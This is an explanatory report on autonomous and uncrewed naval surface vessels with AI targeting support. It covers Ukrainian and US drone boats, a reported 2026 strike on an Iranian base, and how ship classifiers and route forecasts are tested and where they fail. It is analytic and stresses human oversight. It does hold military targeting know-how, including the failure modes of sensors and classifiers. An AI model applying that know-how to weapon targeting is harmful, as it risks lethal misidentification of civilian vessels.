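# Autonomous surface vessels with AI targeting support: reliability, human oversight and escalation at sea

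## What these vessels are and what the AI does

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard. Operators may steer it over a radio or satellite link, its own software may steer it, or the two may share the steering. The term covers both speedboats and ships of fifty metres or more, armed or unarmed. An autonomous surface vessel is a USV that can navigate and carry out tasks without continuous human steering.

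Navies tried unmanned attack boats long before they had the software to run them. For the landings in southern France in August 1944, the US Navy loaded converted landing craft with four tons of TNT and steered them by radio into the obstacles off the beaches. Some cleared lanes as planned. At another beach most of them malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy several that veered towards friendly ships (Inside Unmanned Systems, *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack*, 2026). Explosive boats returned in January 2017, when Houthi forces in Yemen hit a Saudi frigate with one, and from 2022 Ukraine used them to drive Russian warships out of occupied Crimea (Altman, *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, 2026). The United States used them to strike an Iranian naval base on 12 July 2026.

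The newer element is AI targeting support, which is software that detects, labels, ranks or predicts possible targets for a person who decides whether to attack. To judge whether the software is safe to rely on, one must first know which of these tasks it performs on a given boat, but public accounts are often vague about this.

### Steering, advising, attacking

The word "autonomous" covers at least three abilities. A vessel may steer itself, which means holding a course, following waypoints and avoiding collisions. It may carry software that advises people on targets. Or it may be an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The Pentagon has a separate review policy for these systems.

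A vessel can have one of these abilities without the others. A survey ship can cross an ocean by itself with no weapon aboard. A crew ashore can pilot an armed boat by hand while software marks possible targets on their screens. A moored naval mine that detonates when a steel hull passes over it arguably has the last ability, though it has no steering or AI.

Popular descriptions tend to use a single scale of autonomy for both steering and the use of force. Hindustan Times' *What are Corsair sea drones?* gives three modes of control: remote piloting, a semi-autonomous mode in which the boat follows a programmed route and operators can step in, and a fully autonomous mode in which AI and onboard navigation identify obstacles, adjust course and complete the mission. These modes mostly describe steering, but "complete the mission" could mean photographing a harbour or sinking a ship. In the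 catalogue of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, *Production Ready, Inexpensive, Maritime Expeditionary sUSV* presents the Corsair, an American drone boat, as an answer to the need for craft that can "detect, intercept, and deter noncooperative vessels with minimal human oversight". This description doesn't separate oversight of steering from the much more serious matter of overseeing the judgement that a vessel is noncooperative and what happens to it next.

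Suppose an operator gives an explosive boat the coordinates of a pier and then loses contact with it. The boat steers itself to the pier and detonates without further approval. Because a person selected the target, the boat resembles a cruise missile more than an autonomous weapon in the sense above. If the operator instead gives the boat an area of sea and a description of the kind of ship to hit, software selects the target, although the hull, engine and autopilot are unchanged.

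Existing boats can perform the peaceful versions of both tasks. *Navy League 2025* (Cushman, 2025) describes a demonstration by Saronic, the Texas company that builds the Corsair, of two simulated missions, neither involving a weapon. In one, the boat followed waypoints. In the other, an operator drew a search area on a screen, and the boat was to find anything inside it using passive sensors, which receive signals without transmitting. An observer could not tell from the hull which kind of instruction a boat had received.

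### One contact, from first echo to damage report

A small USV might be keeping watch near an anchored tanker at dusk when its radar detects an object four nautical miles from the USV and seven from the tanker. Operators would call this object a contact, meaning something a sensor has detected but no one has yet identified.

Radar detects objects by sending out radio pulses, and uses the echoes to measure their distance and direction in darkness and most weather. It can't identify a vessel's name, flag or purpose. The strength of an echo depends on material and angle as well as size, so a wooden or fibreglass boat can disappear among the reflections from waves while a smaller steel object shows up clearly. Transmitting also reveals the radar user's position.

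**Track.** Software joins successive echoes into a track, the recorded positions, speeds and courses of one contact over time. After a few minutes, the track shows the contact moving at 14 knots, roughly towards the tanker. When two boats cross close together, the software may mistakenly add the second boat's movements to the first boat's track.

The software then compares the track with data from AIS, the Automatic Identification System, through which ships broadcast their name, type, position and course. A match would supply a name within seconds, at distances where a camera shows nothing useful, but the name would only be what the crew or owner had entered. In this case there is no match, which proves little. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on larger cargo ships (from 300 gross tons on international voyages). Warships are exempt, and many fishing boats carry no transmitter.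 Crews can also switch AIS off or broadcast false data.

**Label.** To label a vessel, the USV needs a picture of it, but a camera on a small boat sits low, which limits how far it can see. The distance to the horizon in nautical miles is about 2.1 times the square root of the camera's height in metres. A camera two metres above the water has a horizon of about three nautical miles, and beyond that the sea hides the lower part of any hull. At three nautical miles, a 15-metre boat seen from the side fills about ten pixels of an image that is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 30 degrees. A zoom lens with a tenth of that field of view would give about a hundred pixels but leave the rest of the 30 degrees unwatched.

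In good light, a daylight camera can show hull shape, deck gear, people, a flag or a painted number. An infrared camera records differences in heat, so it works at night, and a hot exhaust stands out. Painted names and numbers often vanish in infrared because the paint is as warm as the hull beneath it. Fog and heavy rain degrade the images from both cameras. Neither camera can show intent or what is under a tarpaulin.

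In classification, a program uses such images to assign the contact to a type, usually with a score, such as "fast patrol boat, 0.71". Identification means establishing which vessel it is and whose it is. This takes more than knowing the type, because a fisherman, a smuggler, a coast guard and a militia may all have bought the same model of speedboat.

Another program forecasts the contact's route. At 14 knots the boat would cover the seven miles to the tanker in half an hour. If its actual course is ten degrees off the forecast, it will pass 1.2 miles from the tanker. Even a correct forecast doesn't show whether the boat is attacking the tanker or going home to a harbour behind it.

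Threat-ranking software combines the label, the speed, the predicted path and perhaps the missing AIS signal into a score, using weights that people chose beforehand, and moves the contact up a list. This step adds no new observations, so an error in the label carries into the score, and the operator may see only a red symbol at the top of a screen.

The design determines how much of the evidence reaches that operator. Saronic (2025) says its control software, Echelon, lets a single operator run several vessels at once, with live video and alerts that bring up "only the most relevant data". Someone in charge of many boats needs such a filter, but it means the software has already narrowed down the evidence before the operator begins to judge it.

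**Human decision.** The operator, or an officer above the operator, can hail the boat by radio, send the USV closer, ask for an aircraft to look, warn the tanker, wait, or order an attack if the law and the rules of engagement permit one. Most of these choices provide more information but take time, and the forecast leaves thirty minutes at most.

**Action and assessment.** After someone fires a weapon, others have to establish whether it hit, what it hit, and whether the software had labelled the target correctly. A camera can confirm an explosion without showing whose boat it was. If the operators hold fire and the boat later lands a catch of fish, they can also use that outcome to check the software's label, provided somebody records it.

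Radar detection and tracking are old techniques that many navies trust, with good reason. The newer machine-learning methods matter most in labelling, forecasting and ranking, three steps between the raw sensor data and the person who decides.

### The vessels in service

Ukraine's Sea Baby is a strike boat that people mostly control remotely. The country's security service, the SBU, develops the boat, and its crews operate it from a bank of screens inside a van, according to Blackburn (2025), in *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone it says can strike anywhere*. The version that the SBU unveiled in October 2025 can carry up to 2,000 kilograms and has a range of 1,500 kilometres. One variant had a multiple-rocket launcher and another a stabilised machine gun. Military Times (2026), citing Russian accounts, adds that the boats can now release six to eight small attack drones from side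 compartments. It also reports that onboard targeting and navigation software lets a boat continue when jamming cuts the link to its operators.

At the unveiling, the SBU's Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said that the new boats had AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting. Blackburn gives no error rate for the system and does not say which sensors feed it or what the operators see. "Friend or foe" also fits the Black Sea poorly, because many ships there are neither, including the merchant ships that carry Ukraine's grain. The software may have a category for neutral vessels, but this is unclear from the public description. The SBU credits sea drones with successful attacks on 11 Russian vessels. This is an impressive record for the weapon but weak evidence about the AI, because crews mainly pilot the boats remotely.

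The Corsair is a smaller, more general-purpose boat, 24 feet (7.3 metres) long, that reaches about 35 knots. The usual figures for range and payload are 1,000 nautical miles and 1,000 pounds, but Cushman gives the range with that payload as 1,000 kilometres, just over half as far. Its cameras work in visible light and infrared, and at the demonstration it had two satellite links. Task Force 59, the US Navy unit in Bahrain that tests uncrewed craft, began fielding Corsairs in March 2026.

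In June, one of these vessels picked up the two crew members of an army helicopter that had come down off Oman. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) calls this the first autonomous search and rescue, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported at the time that military officials had told American media an operator piloted the boat remotely. Boats that can steer themselves are evidently called autonomous even when a person is steering them.

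The larger American vessels have so far mainly carried sensors. Sea Hunter and Seahawk are each about 41 metres long, and the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) describes them as distributed sensor platforms that extend the view of crewed ships and help hunt submarines. Both were experimental until 2026. In January, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) reported that Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the Navy's development group for such craft, planned to put Seahawk into a carrier strike group, which consists of an aircraft carrier and its escorts.

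That happened in the autumn, when an uncrewed vessel sailed with the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*. Accounts differ on the date. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) has the group leaving San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* has the carrier under way on 8 October. Leidos, which built the vessel, identifies it as Seahawk. Leidos delivered Seahawk unarmed in 2021, and the Navy has not disclosed its current equipment. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told an audience on 14 October to "imagine having more guns out there", but that expresses an ambition and doesn't show that this vessel is armed.

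Leidos's claims for Seahawk concern seamanship. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) lists autonomous navigation and perception, collision avoidance, automatic routing around restricted areas, and a test in which the ship reached its waypoints without GPS. The successors will be able to carry far more. Naval Today's *Saronic launches first Marauder MUSV* (2026) reports that the Marauder has a payload of up to 150 metric tons and a range of up to 5,400 nautical miles, and Sandboxx (2026) reports a plan to demonstrate launching hypersonic missiles from it in 2027.

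Navies want these craft mainly because they carry no crew who could be killed. The helicopter crew in June were within range of Iranian fire, and the Corsair went in without exposing a rescue crew to the same risk. More vessels also mean more sensors in more places. Before the strike on Iran, American drone boats in the region mostly did surveillance. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) describes a Red Sea mission to observe the "pattern of life", the ordinary traffic against which something unusual might stand out.

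These vessels have a cost advantage over some weapons but not all. A Sea Baby or a Magura, Ukraine's other main type, costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which Military Times reports is less than a modern torpedo. Inside Unmanned Systems puts a Corsair at roughly $1 million to $1.2 million. That is less than a Tomahawk cruise missile but many times the price of a guided glide bomb, which is an alternative only if an aircraft can get close enough to drop it.

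Supporters also hope that such boats will improve the decision whether to fire. An operator can send an empty boat close to a doubtful contact for a second look, and there is less pressure to shoot early because no sailors are in danger. This argument is reasonable, but an operator with many boats has less attention for each contact. Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat* counts the freedom to take risks among the boats' attractions, but operators can use that freedom to attack as much as to wait. The makers' published figures do not help to determine which they will do. Leidos cites more than 200,000 nautical miles of safe autonomous operation, and WorkBoat (2026) reports a trial in which eight Corsairs ran beyond the operators' line of sight, with continuous transits of more than 92 hours. These figures are evidence of steering and endurance, but not of how often the software mistakes a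 fishing boat for a patrol boat.

### The strike on Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs carrying explosives hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main base on the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the attack the next day in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026). CENTCOM identified the target and the number and type of boats, and claimed that American forces had never before used sea drones in combat and that the strikes degraded Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. An earlier release (CENTCOM, 2026) describes the boats as part of a wave of strikes by aircraft, ships and drones on dozens of targets.

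The 24-second video, as described in Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026), shows three boats approaching the shore one by one and a view from what seems to be the bow of one of them as it nears a dock with a small submersible on it. It ends with three explosions. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) notes that there is no damage assessment, so only CENTCOM's statement supports the claim about shipping.

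CENTCOM's text does not mention AI or say who or what steered the boats. Saronic confirmed that they were a military variant of the Corsair but added no technical detail. New Atlas states that they approached "under autonomous control" and cites CENTCOM, whose published text does not support this. New Atlas also attributes the attack to Task Force 59, but The Aviationist (2026) reports that a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM ran it directly. Sandboxx writes that Corsairs can run autonomously or by remote control, with a person in the loop for decisions such as using munitions, but it names no source and does not claim to describe what happened on 12 July.

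The boat blew up but its bow footage survived, so the boat probably sent it over a data link during the final run. An operator could therefore have been watching, and may have been steering. The boat may also have been following waypoints while people looked on. The public evidence does not show which happened, or whether software recognised or chose anything.

It may not have needed to, because a maintenance pier doesn't move. Planners can study it for months in satellite images, compare it with charts and older photographs, have lawyers and intelligence officers review the file, and then give the boat its coordinates. The Aviationist shows that an outside analyst had located the site by the next day from the released video alone. The boat's remaining problem is mainly navigation, though some uncertainty remains because workers and submarines come and go, so a last look before impact is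 worth having.

Most of those advantages are lost when the target is a ship under way. Someone has to find it, distinguish it from nearby ships, work out whose it is, and then confirm that the vessel the weapon is aimed at is still the one they identified. At 15 knots, a ship covers two and a half nautical miles in ten minutes. If the watchers lose track of it for that long and do not know its course, it could be anywhere within about 20 square nautical miles, and a busy strait will have other ships in that area. The cameras and the classifier then have to pick it out again.

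## Checking the ship classifier

The program that identifies ships in camera pictures is usually a neural object detector, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic with tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Programmers supply thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box round each ship and named its type. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the program's boxes and names come close to the human ones. The finished program contains no definition of a patrol boat that an assessor could check, so the assessor has to judge it by its results on pictures not used in training.

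### From picture to label

A colour picture enters the network as a grid with three numbers for every pixel. Early layers respond to edges and spots of contrast, and later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as the outline of a wheelhouse. Most networks use a coarser grid in later layers, where one cell may cover a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. The network computes its detections from these cells.

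*Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (Barisic Kulas, Petric and Bogdan, 2025) describes a program that ran on a flying drone, which had to find one particular boat at a 2023 competition in Abu Dhabi. For each candidate, the detector returned a class, the centre, width and height of a box, and a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 for "boat" may not mean that there is an 80% probability that the object is a boat.

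Software then discards every detection whose score falls below a threshold. With a low threshold, a USV's operator sees distant fishing boats but also many wave crests wrongly detected as vessels. A higher threshold removes most of the wave crests and some of the boats. The right threshold depends on the use. False alarms are tolerable in collision avoidance because a needless turn does little harm. In targeting support, a false alarm can put a fishing crew on a list of threats, and a missed attacker can kill a tanker's crew.

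### What the scores measure

Suppose 20 patrol boats pass a USV in a week, and the classifier labels 25 contacts as patrol boats, 16 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of those labels that are correct, is 16 out of 25, or 64%. Its recall, the share of the real patrol boats that it finds, is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

Precision and recall can differ widely. On one recording, the identification method of Barisic Kulas and colleagues had a precision of 99.6% and a recall of 54.0%. It was almost never wrong when it flagged the target boat, but it missed it nearly half the time. On a recording from another day, both figures were 99.7%. Only two or three boats were on the water in each recording, which left little room for false alarms.

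Researchers often publish average precision (AP), which combines results from all score thresholds into one number. A box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the human's box reaches a set minimum. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The tester lowers the score threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. A perfect detector gets 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for the separate classes, such as "vessel" and "buoy". Researchers commonly average both measures over ten intersection-over-union minimums, from 0.5 to 0.95.

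The overlap rule penalizes small objects more heavily. If a box 8 pixels wide is 3 pixels too far to one side, the overlap falls to 0.45 and the detection fails at every level. The same error leaves an overlap of 0.94 for a box 100 pixels wide. A low AP can therefore mean that the program missed boats or that it drew their boxes loosely, and an assessor needs to know which. AP also doesn't show how the program performs at the one threshold its users will choose.

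A confusion matrix shows which kinds of mistake the classifier makes. It is a table with a row for each true ship type and a column for each label the program assigned. It counts fishing boats labeled "patrol boat" in one cell and patrol boats labeled "fishing boat" in another, whereas a single accuracy figure combines the two errors.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) show that overall accuracy can be misleading. They trained classifiers to sort satellite radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats, then applied them to images from a different satellite. One classifier was right 64.5% of the time, but it had labelled almost everything as cargo, and cargo ships made up 1,693 of the 2,626 images, which is also 64.5%. It recognised 99.8% of the cargo ships, none of the tankers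 and 0.3% of the fishing boats. The mean of those three rates, called balanced accuracy, was 33.3%, the same as if it had labelled every image as cargo.

Calibration is the match between a classifier's confidence scores and how often it is right. If a classifier labels 200 contacts "patrol boat" with scores near 0.7, about 140 of them should be patrol boats. If only 90 are, the classifier is overconfident, and an officer who reads its scores as probabilities will be overconfident too.

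### Recent public benchmarks

The largest public collection of ship images shows ships from above. In *VesselBench-800K*, Hong, Li and Chanussot (2026) assembled 800,000 satellite and aerial images, both optical and radar, containing about 1.36 million vessels. They compared six detectors, and the best had an average precision (AP) of 0.586 with optical images, 0.501 with radar images and 0.629 with both. In the combined test, its AP was 0.878 on large vessels (more than 96 by 96 pixels) but only 0.489 on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

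Every box in this collection is labelled "vessel", so the scores don't measure how well a model tells one type of vessel from another. About 90% of the radar images are synthetic, generated by a program from the optical images. These can't reveal a ship that cloud hid from the optical camera, so the gain from combining radar and optical images is weak evidence that doing so would help in bad weather. Hong and colleagues also split the images at random between training and testing, and acknowledge that nearby places may appear in both sets, which would make the test easier than finding ships in a new stretch of sea.

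*MVTD* (Bakht, Ud Din and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a USV's own view. It contains 182 video sequences (150,058 frames) of boats, ships, sailboats and USVs, filmed from the shore and from a USV. The test gives a tracking program a correct box round a vessel in the first frame, and the program has to keep the box on that vessel. The main score is roughly the average overlap with the box a human drew, on a scale to 100. The best of 14 existing trackers scored 68.65. After further training on part of the maritime footage, the best reached 75.14, though the lower figure appears to cover the whole collection and the higher one only its test portion. A good tracker would help a USV keep watching a contact that somebody has already identified, but its score is no evidence that the identification was right.

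Contests at an annual workshop on maritime computer vision provide a further check, because the organisers withhold the correct answers for the test images. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with 381 thermal test images from German, British and Dutch waters. The winner's AP was 0.487, or 0.827 when an overlap of one half was enough to count as a correct detection. That is respectable for a training set of only 704 images, but the winning entry combined six networks and needed two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor. In two minutes, a boat at 35 knots travels more than a nautical mile. The winners had also trained on the test images, without the answers, which is impossible with images a boat has yet to take. The organisers' basic detector processed about 32 images a second and had an AP of 0.314.

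Another of the 2026 contests required programs to process at least 30 images a second on a small onboard device. The best entry detected obstacles such as boats, buoys and swimmers with 62.6% precision and 69.7% recall. A similar contest in 2025 had no such limit, and its leading program reached 81.6% precision and 88.0% recall, according to Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025), in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*. The runner-up in 2025 produced the fewest false alarms on small obstacles but had more misses. A maker who quotes an accuracy figure should therefore also name the computer used in the test, since the one aboard a small vessel may be much weaker.

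### How far other viewpoints can stand in

The most detailed ship labels are for overhead images. *LiM-YOLO* (2025) uses a satellite image collection with 24 ship classes. *IFShip* (2024) uses 16 categories and recognises an aircraft carrier by details such as the layout of its flight deck and the aircraft parked there. In an image from a camera two metres above the water, that deck is a thin line and its edge may hide the aircraft. The low camera instead shows the profile of the hull, mast and funnel, most of which an overhead image flattens.

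Shore cameras show more of a ship's profile but have their own limits. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) describes 3,505 images of seven ship types, which two cameras took in one autumn. The labels came from AIS, so vessels that don't broadcast can't be labelled, and those are often the ones a navy most wants to recognise. With only two viewpoints, a classifier may learn the background along with the ships.

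Barisic Kulas and colleagues measured the effect of viewpoint in the opposite direction. A detector trained only on pictures taken from boats had an mAP of 0.517 and 0.558 on the flying drone's two recordings. A detector also trained on aerial pictures reached 0.773 and 0.817. Its training set was larger and contained pictures of the competition's target boat, so viewpoint accounts for only part of the gap. The gap was much smaller when an overlap of one half counted as a correct detection (0.867 against 0.929 on one recording, 0.946 against 0.992 on the other). The detector trained only on pictures taken from boats still found most boats but placed its boxes less exactly.

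Overhead and harbour pictures are thus useful for early training, when a network has to learn what hulls and water look like, but they can't replace a test with the USV's own camera at its own height. In the experiment by Awais and colleagues, switching from one radar satellite to another left classifiers doing no better than guessing, and switching from a satellite to a camera near the waterline is a much larger change. None of the benchmarks above measures whether such a camera can tell a patrol boat from a fishing boat of the same length.

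### Ordinary causes of error

Distance causes much of the classifier's error because far-off vessels fill few pixels. In the thermal contest, 63.4% of the objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the teams found that working at a higher resolution helped more than anything else. The 15-metre boat at three nautical miles spans ten pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide, but only four in the 768-pixel-wide images used in the contest for onboard devices. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) explains that coarse layers of a network can lose small objects altogether, while fine layers preserve them together with the ripples, glints and rain that resemble them.

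The boat's angle to the camera also affects how much the classifier can see. A boat coming straight at the camera, the approach that worries an operator most, shows its beam of perhaps four metres and hides its length. It would be less than three pixels wide in the same picture, so this angle gives the classifier the least evidence.

The boat's motion and conditions at sea also degrade images from a camera on a small boat. Bakht and colleagues list sun glare, splashes on the lens, vibration and motion blur as problems for their USV-mounted camera, and found that trackers struggled with hulls that blend into the water. With the 30-degree lens of the ten-pixel example, each degree takes up 64 pixels. If the bow pitches at five degrees a second, an exposure of a fiftieth of a second smears every point over about six pixels, while a low boat at three miles may be only two pixels high. Stabilised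 mounts and shorter exposures reduce the blur, though a short exposure needs good light. Software can also remove some errors. One team in the thermal contest located the skyline and deleted buoy detections above it, which raised its AP by 0.012.

Detecting obstacles at night remains hard even with several sensors. In one 2026 contest, programs received colour images, thermal images and laser range measurements. The winner's overlap score for moving obstacles fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night, and the second-placed entry's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of darkness somewhat, because teams had the answers for the daytime images but not for the night ones. The drop is still large enough to justify asking for night results separately.

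The most careful measurements of detection in fog concern drones in the sky. Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added artificial fog to video at ten levels of thickness. The detector's average precision fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog, and most of the loss came in light to moderate fog. Training on foggy images improved the results at every fog level but lowered the score in clear air by 9.1%, and it did not prevent the collapse in the thickest fog. The exact numbers won't apply to ships, but the steep loss in light to moderate fog may well. If so, a claim that a classifier "works in fog" means little without a visibility in metres.

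The program is worse at recognising ship types when its training data includes few examples of them. The best classifier in the study by Awais and colleagues, tested on images from the same source as its training data, recognised 86% of cargo ships and 53% of fishing boats in one collection. In the other collection, it recognised 93% of cargo ships, 37% of fishing boats and 29% of tankers. Programmers can show the rare images more often during training, but repeating images of one militia's speedboat doesn't add images of other hulls.

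Some errors are in the labels. One team in the thermal contest noticed that the official labels were inconsistent for wind turbines. Correcting them raised the team's AP by 0.027, more than any other single technique in the contest.

### When the right answer is not on the list

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier must place every image in one of the classes it was trained on, even an image of something it has never processed before. Engineers call such an image out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the training data.

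A classifier can give a wrong label a high percentage because of how it calculates percentages. The last step in many classifiers, the softmax function, turns a raw score for each class into a percentage. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose a classifier's only labels are "cargo ship", "fishing boat" and "tanker", and it gives a picture of a patrol boat raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts these to 94% for "cargo ship". Raw scores of −4, −7 and −8 would give the same 94%, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. The percentage means that the picture fits "cargo ship" far better than the other two labels, but it may still fit "cargo ship" very badly.

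Many detectors score each class separately instead of having to pick one, and they report nothing if every score is low. An unfamiliar boat is then missing from the screen, which may be worse than a wrong label.

A safer design lets the program report a contact as "unknown" and pass the picture to a person. To do this, the program needs a measure of how unfamiliar the picture is. One measure, called energy, uses the overall level of the raw scores, which the softmax function discards, and would separate the two cases above. Other methods measure the distance between the new picture and typical members of each known class, or run the network several times with random parts switched off and check how much the answers vary.

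Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, tested such measures on seven classes, including sailboats, leisure craft, commercial vessels and buoys. Their basic classifier was right on 97.6% of familiar images. When they set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar, 55% of unfamiliar images also passed. Training the network with artificial outliers and an energy measure reduced this to 32%, and ten repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off brought it to 31%. The unfamiliar images showed textures, house numbers and everyday scenes. A patrol boat looks much more like a leisure craft than these images do, so a navy should expect a larger share of unfamiliar vessels to pass as familiar.

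Another technique limits the size of the raw scores during training. It nearly halved the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected in a standard collection of small photographs, but raised that share to 89% on the ship images, so a method's good results elsewhere are evidently a poor guide to its performance at sea.

Awais and colleagues left one type of real ship out of the training and measured how often a ship of that type got a higher uncertainty score than a ship of a known type. Guessing would give 50%. With tankers left out, the distance measure scored 88% on one collection and 48% on the other, in each case with the best of six networks. The ordinary softmax score reached at most 43% on the first collection, so the classifiers tended to be more confident about tankers than about the ship types they were trained on.

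Abstention is still worth having if someone has tested it on the types of vessel missing from the training data. It also adds work, because a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar ships sends the other 5% to the operator, or 50 extra pictures for every thousand familiar contacts.

### Few threats, many false alarms

Even a well-tested classifier can produce mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. The share of alarms that are false depends on the classifier's recall, the base rate (the share of all contacts that are hostile) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless contacts that the system flags).

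Take 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are hostile. The system catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Contacts | Flagged at the first check | Still flagged after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 5 | 4.75 | 4.3 |
| Harmless | 995 | 29.85 | 3.0 |
| Hostile share | 0.5% | 14% | 59% |

The first check raises about 35 alarms, and about 5 of them are true, so an alarm is 14% likely to be right. An officer who hears that the system "catches 95% of threats" may wrongly assume that this likelihood is 95%. Accuracy is even more misleading, because this system classifies 97% of contacts correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly.

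The second check in the table passes 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. This raises the share of alarms that are real to about 59%, so roughly two in five are still false. The second check also discards some real threats, so the two checks together miss about one attacker in seven, compared with one in twenty for the first check alone.

The hostile share is 59% only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If the first program mistakes a deck crane for a gun, a second program that examines the same picture, or that learned from the same training photographs, may well make the same mistake. If the second check let through half of the false alarms, the hostile share would be only 22%. A radio call or a view from another angle adds much more information than a second program examining the same ten pixels.

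A test can hide this problem if hostile contacts are much more common in it than at sea. If half of 1,000 test contacts are hostile, the first check produces 475 true alarms and 15 false ones, so 97% of its alarms are right. Confidence scores are distorted in the same way. If a score of 0.71 for "hostile" is well calibrated in that test, it corresponds to a probability of only about 1% where 5 contacts in 1,000 are hostile, assuming that the vessels look alike in both places. Even a correct classification from camera images can at best identify the type of vessel, which doesn't settle whether anyone may lawfully attack it. Crews that disguise their boats will also cause errors that ordinary test sets don't capture.

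### Questions for a claimed accuracy figure

Public claims about naval systems often include no figures. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* describes a demonstration in which three USVs with onboard recognition software found simulated threat vessels and surrounded them. The article says this validated the concept, but it doesn't report how many harmless boats the software examined, how many of those it flagged or how many threats it missed, so software that flagged every boat in sight could have passed the same demonstration.

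When a maker does offer a percentage, an assessor should ask:

- Is it precision, recall, average precision or plain accuracy? At which threshold, and did the developers fix that threshold before they saw the results?
- What is one trial: a video frame, a contact or a whole patrol? At 30 frames a second, one false alarm in every thousand frames comes to nearly two a minute.
- How many hostile and harmless vessels were in the test, how does that mix compare with the waters where the boat will work, and were there enough trials to support the percentage?
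- What does the full confusion matrix show? How many fishing boats received a military label?
- What are the results for small, distant and bow-on vessels, at night, in fog and in a rough sea?
- Did any test picture show a ship, harbour or day that also appeared in the training pictures?
- Did the testers use the camera, mounting height, computer and software version that will go to sea?
- Which vessel types did the training leave out, and what did the program do with them? Does the percentage include the contacts that it declined to label?
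- Who established what each test vessel really was, and from what evidence?

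## Checking the route forecast

Operators use a route forecast to aim a camera, to send a USV to meet another vessel, to find a lost contact, or, as with the boat heading towards the tanker, to estimate how much time they have. A forecast is easier to check than a ship label, because anyone who keeps watching learns the true position within the hour.

### Four ways to forecast a route

The simplest method assumes that the vessel will keep its current course and speed. A ship travelling at 15 knots would then be 7.5 nautical miles further along its course after 30 minutes. If its actual speed differs by 2 knots, it will be 1 nautical mile ahead of or behind the forecast position. If its actual course differs by 10 degrees, it will be about 1.3 nautical miles to one side (7.5 times the sine of 10 degrees). After an hour, both errors will be twice as large.

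Those figures apply only if the ship keeps to a straight path. If it can turn freely at up to 15 knots, then after half an hour it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 7.5 nautical miles, which covers about 177 square nautical miles (π × 7.5²). After an hour the area is four times as large, about 707 square nautical miles. Most ships stay within a small part of the circle, because leaving the route burns extra fuel and because shoals and traffic lanes confine them. The more elaborate methods all estimate which part that will be.

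The straight-line method fails at bends in a channel, near ports and with fishing boats, which turn often. *NaviAIS* (2026) finds that the errors of such fixed-motion methods grow rapidly in real waterways, where the shape of the lane and the movements of nearby vessels also affect a ship's course.

The Kalman filter, which radar trackers have used for decades, estimates both a vessel's position and the likely error in that estimate. It predicts the vessel's next position from its estimated velocity and increases the uncertainty to match. When a new radar or AIS report arrives, the filter takes a weighted average of the prediction and the report. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 100 metres and the radar report has one of 50 metres. The weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so the radar report gets 80%, and the combined estimate has a typical error of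 about 45 metres, smaller than either.

A forecast repeats the first step without new reports. If the velocity estimate has a typical error of 1 knot both north–south and east–west, a circle meant to contain the ship 95% of the time covers about 5 square miles after 30 minutes, compared with the 177 square miles the ship could reach. The circle is that reliable only if the ship moves as the filter assumes, usually at a steady velocity with small random disturbances. Just before a planned turn, the circle will be small but in the wrong place. Engineers can assume larger disturbances, but that also widens the circle for ships that go straight.

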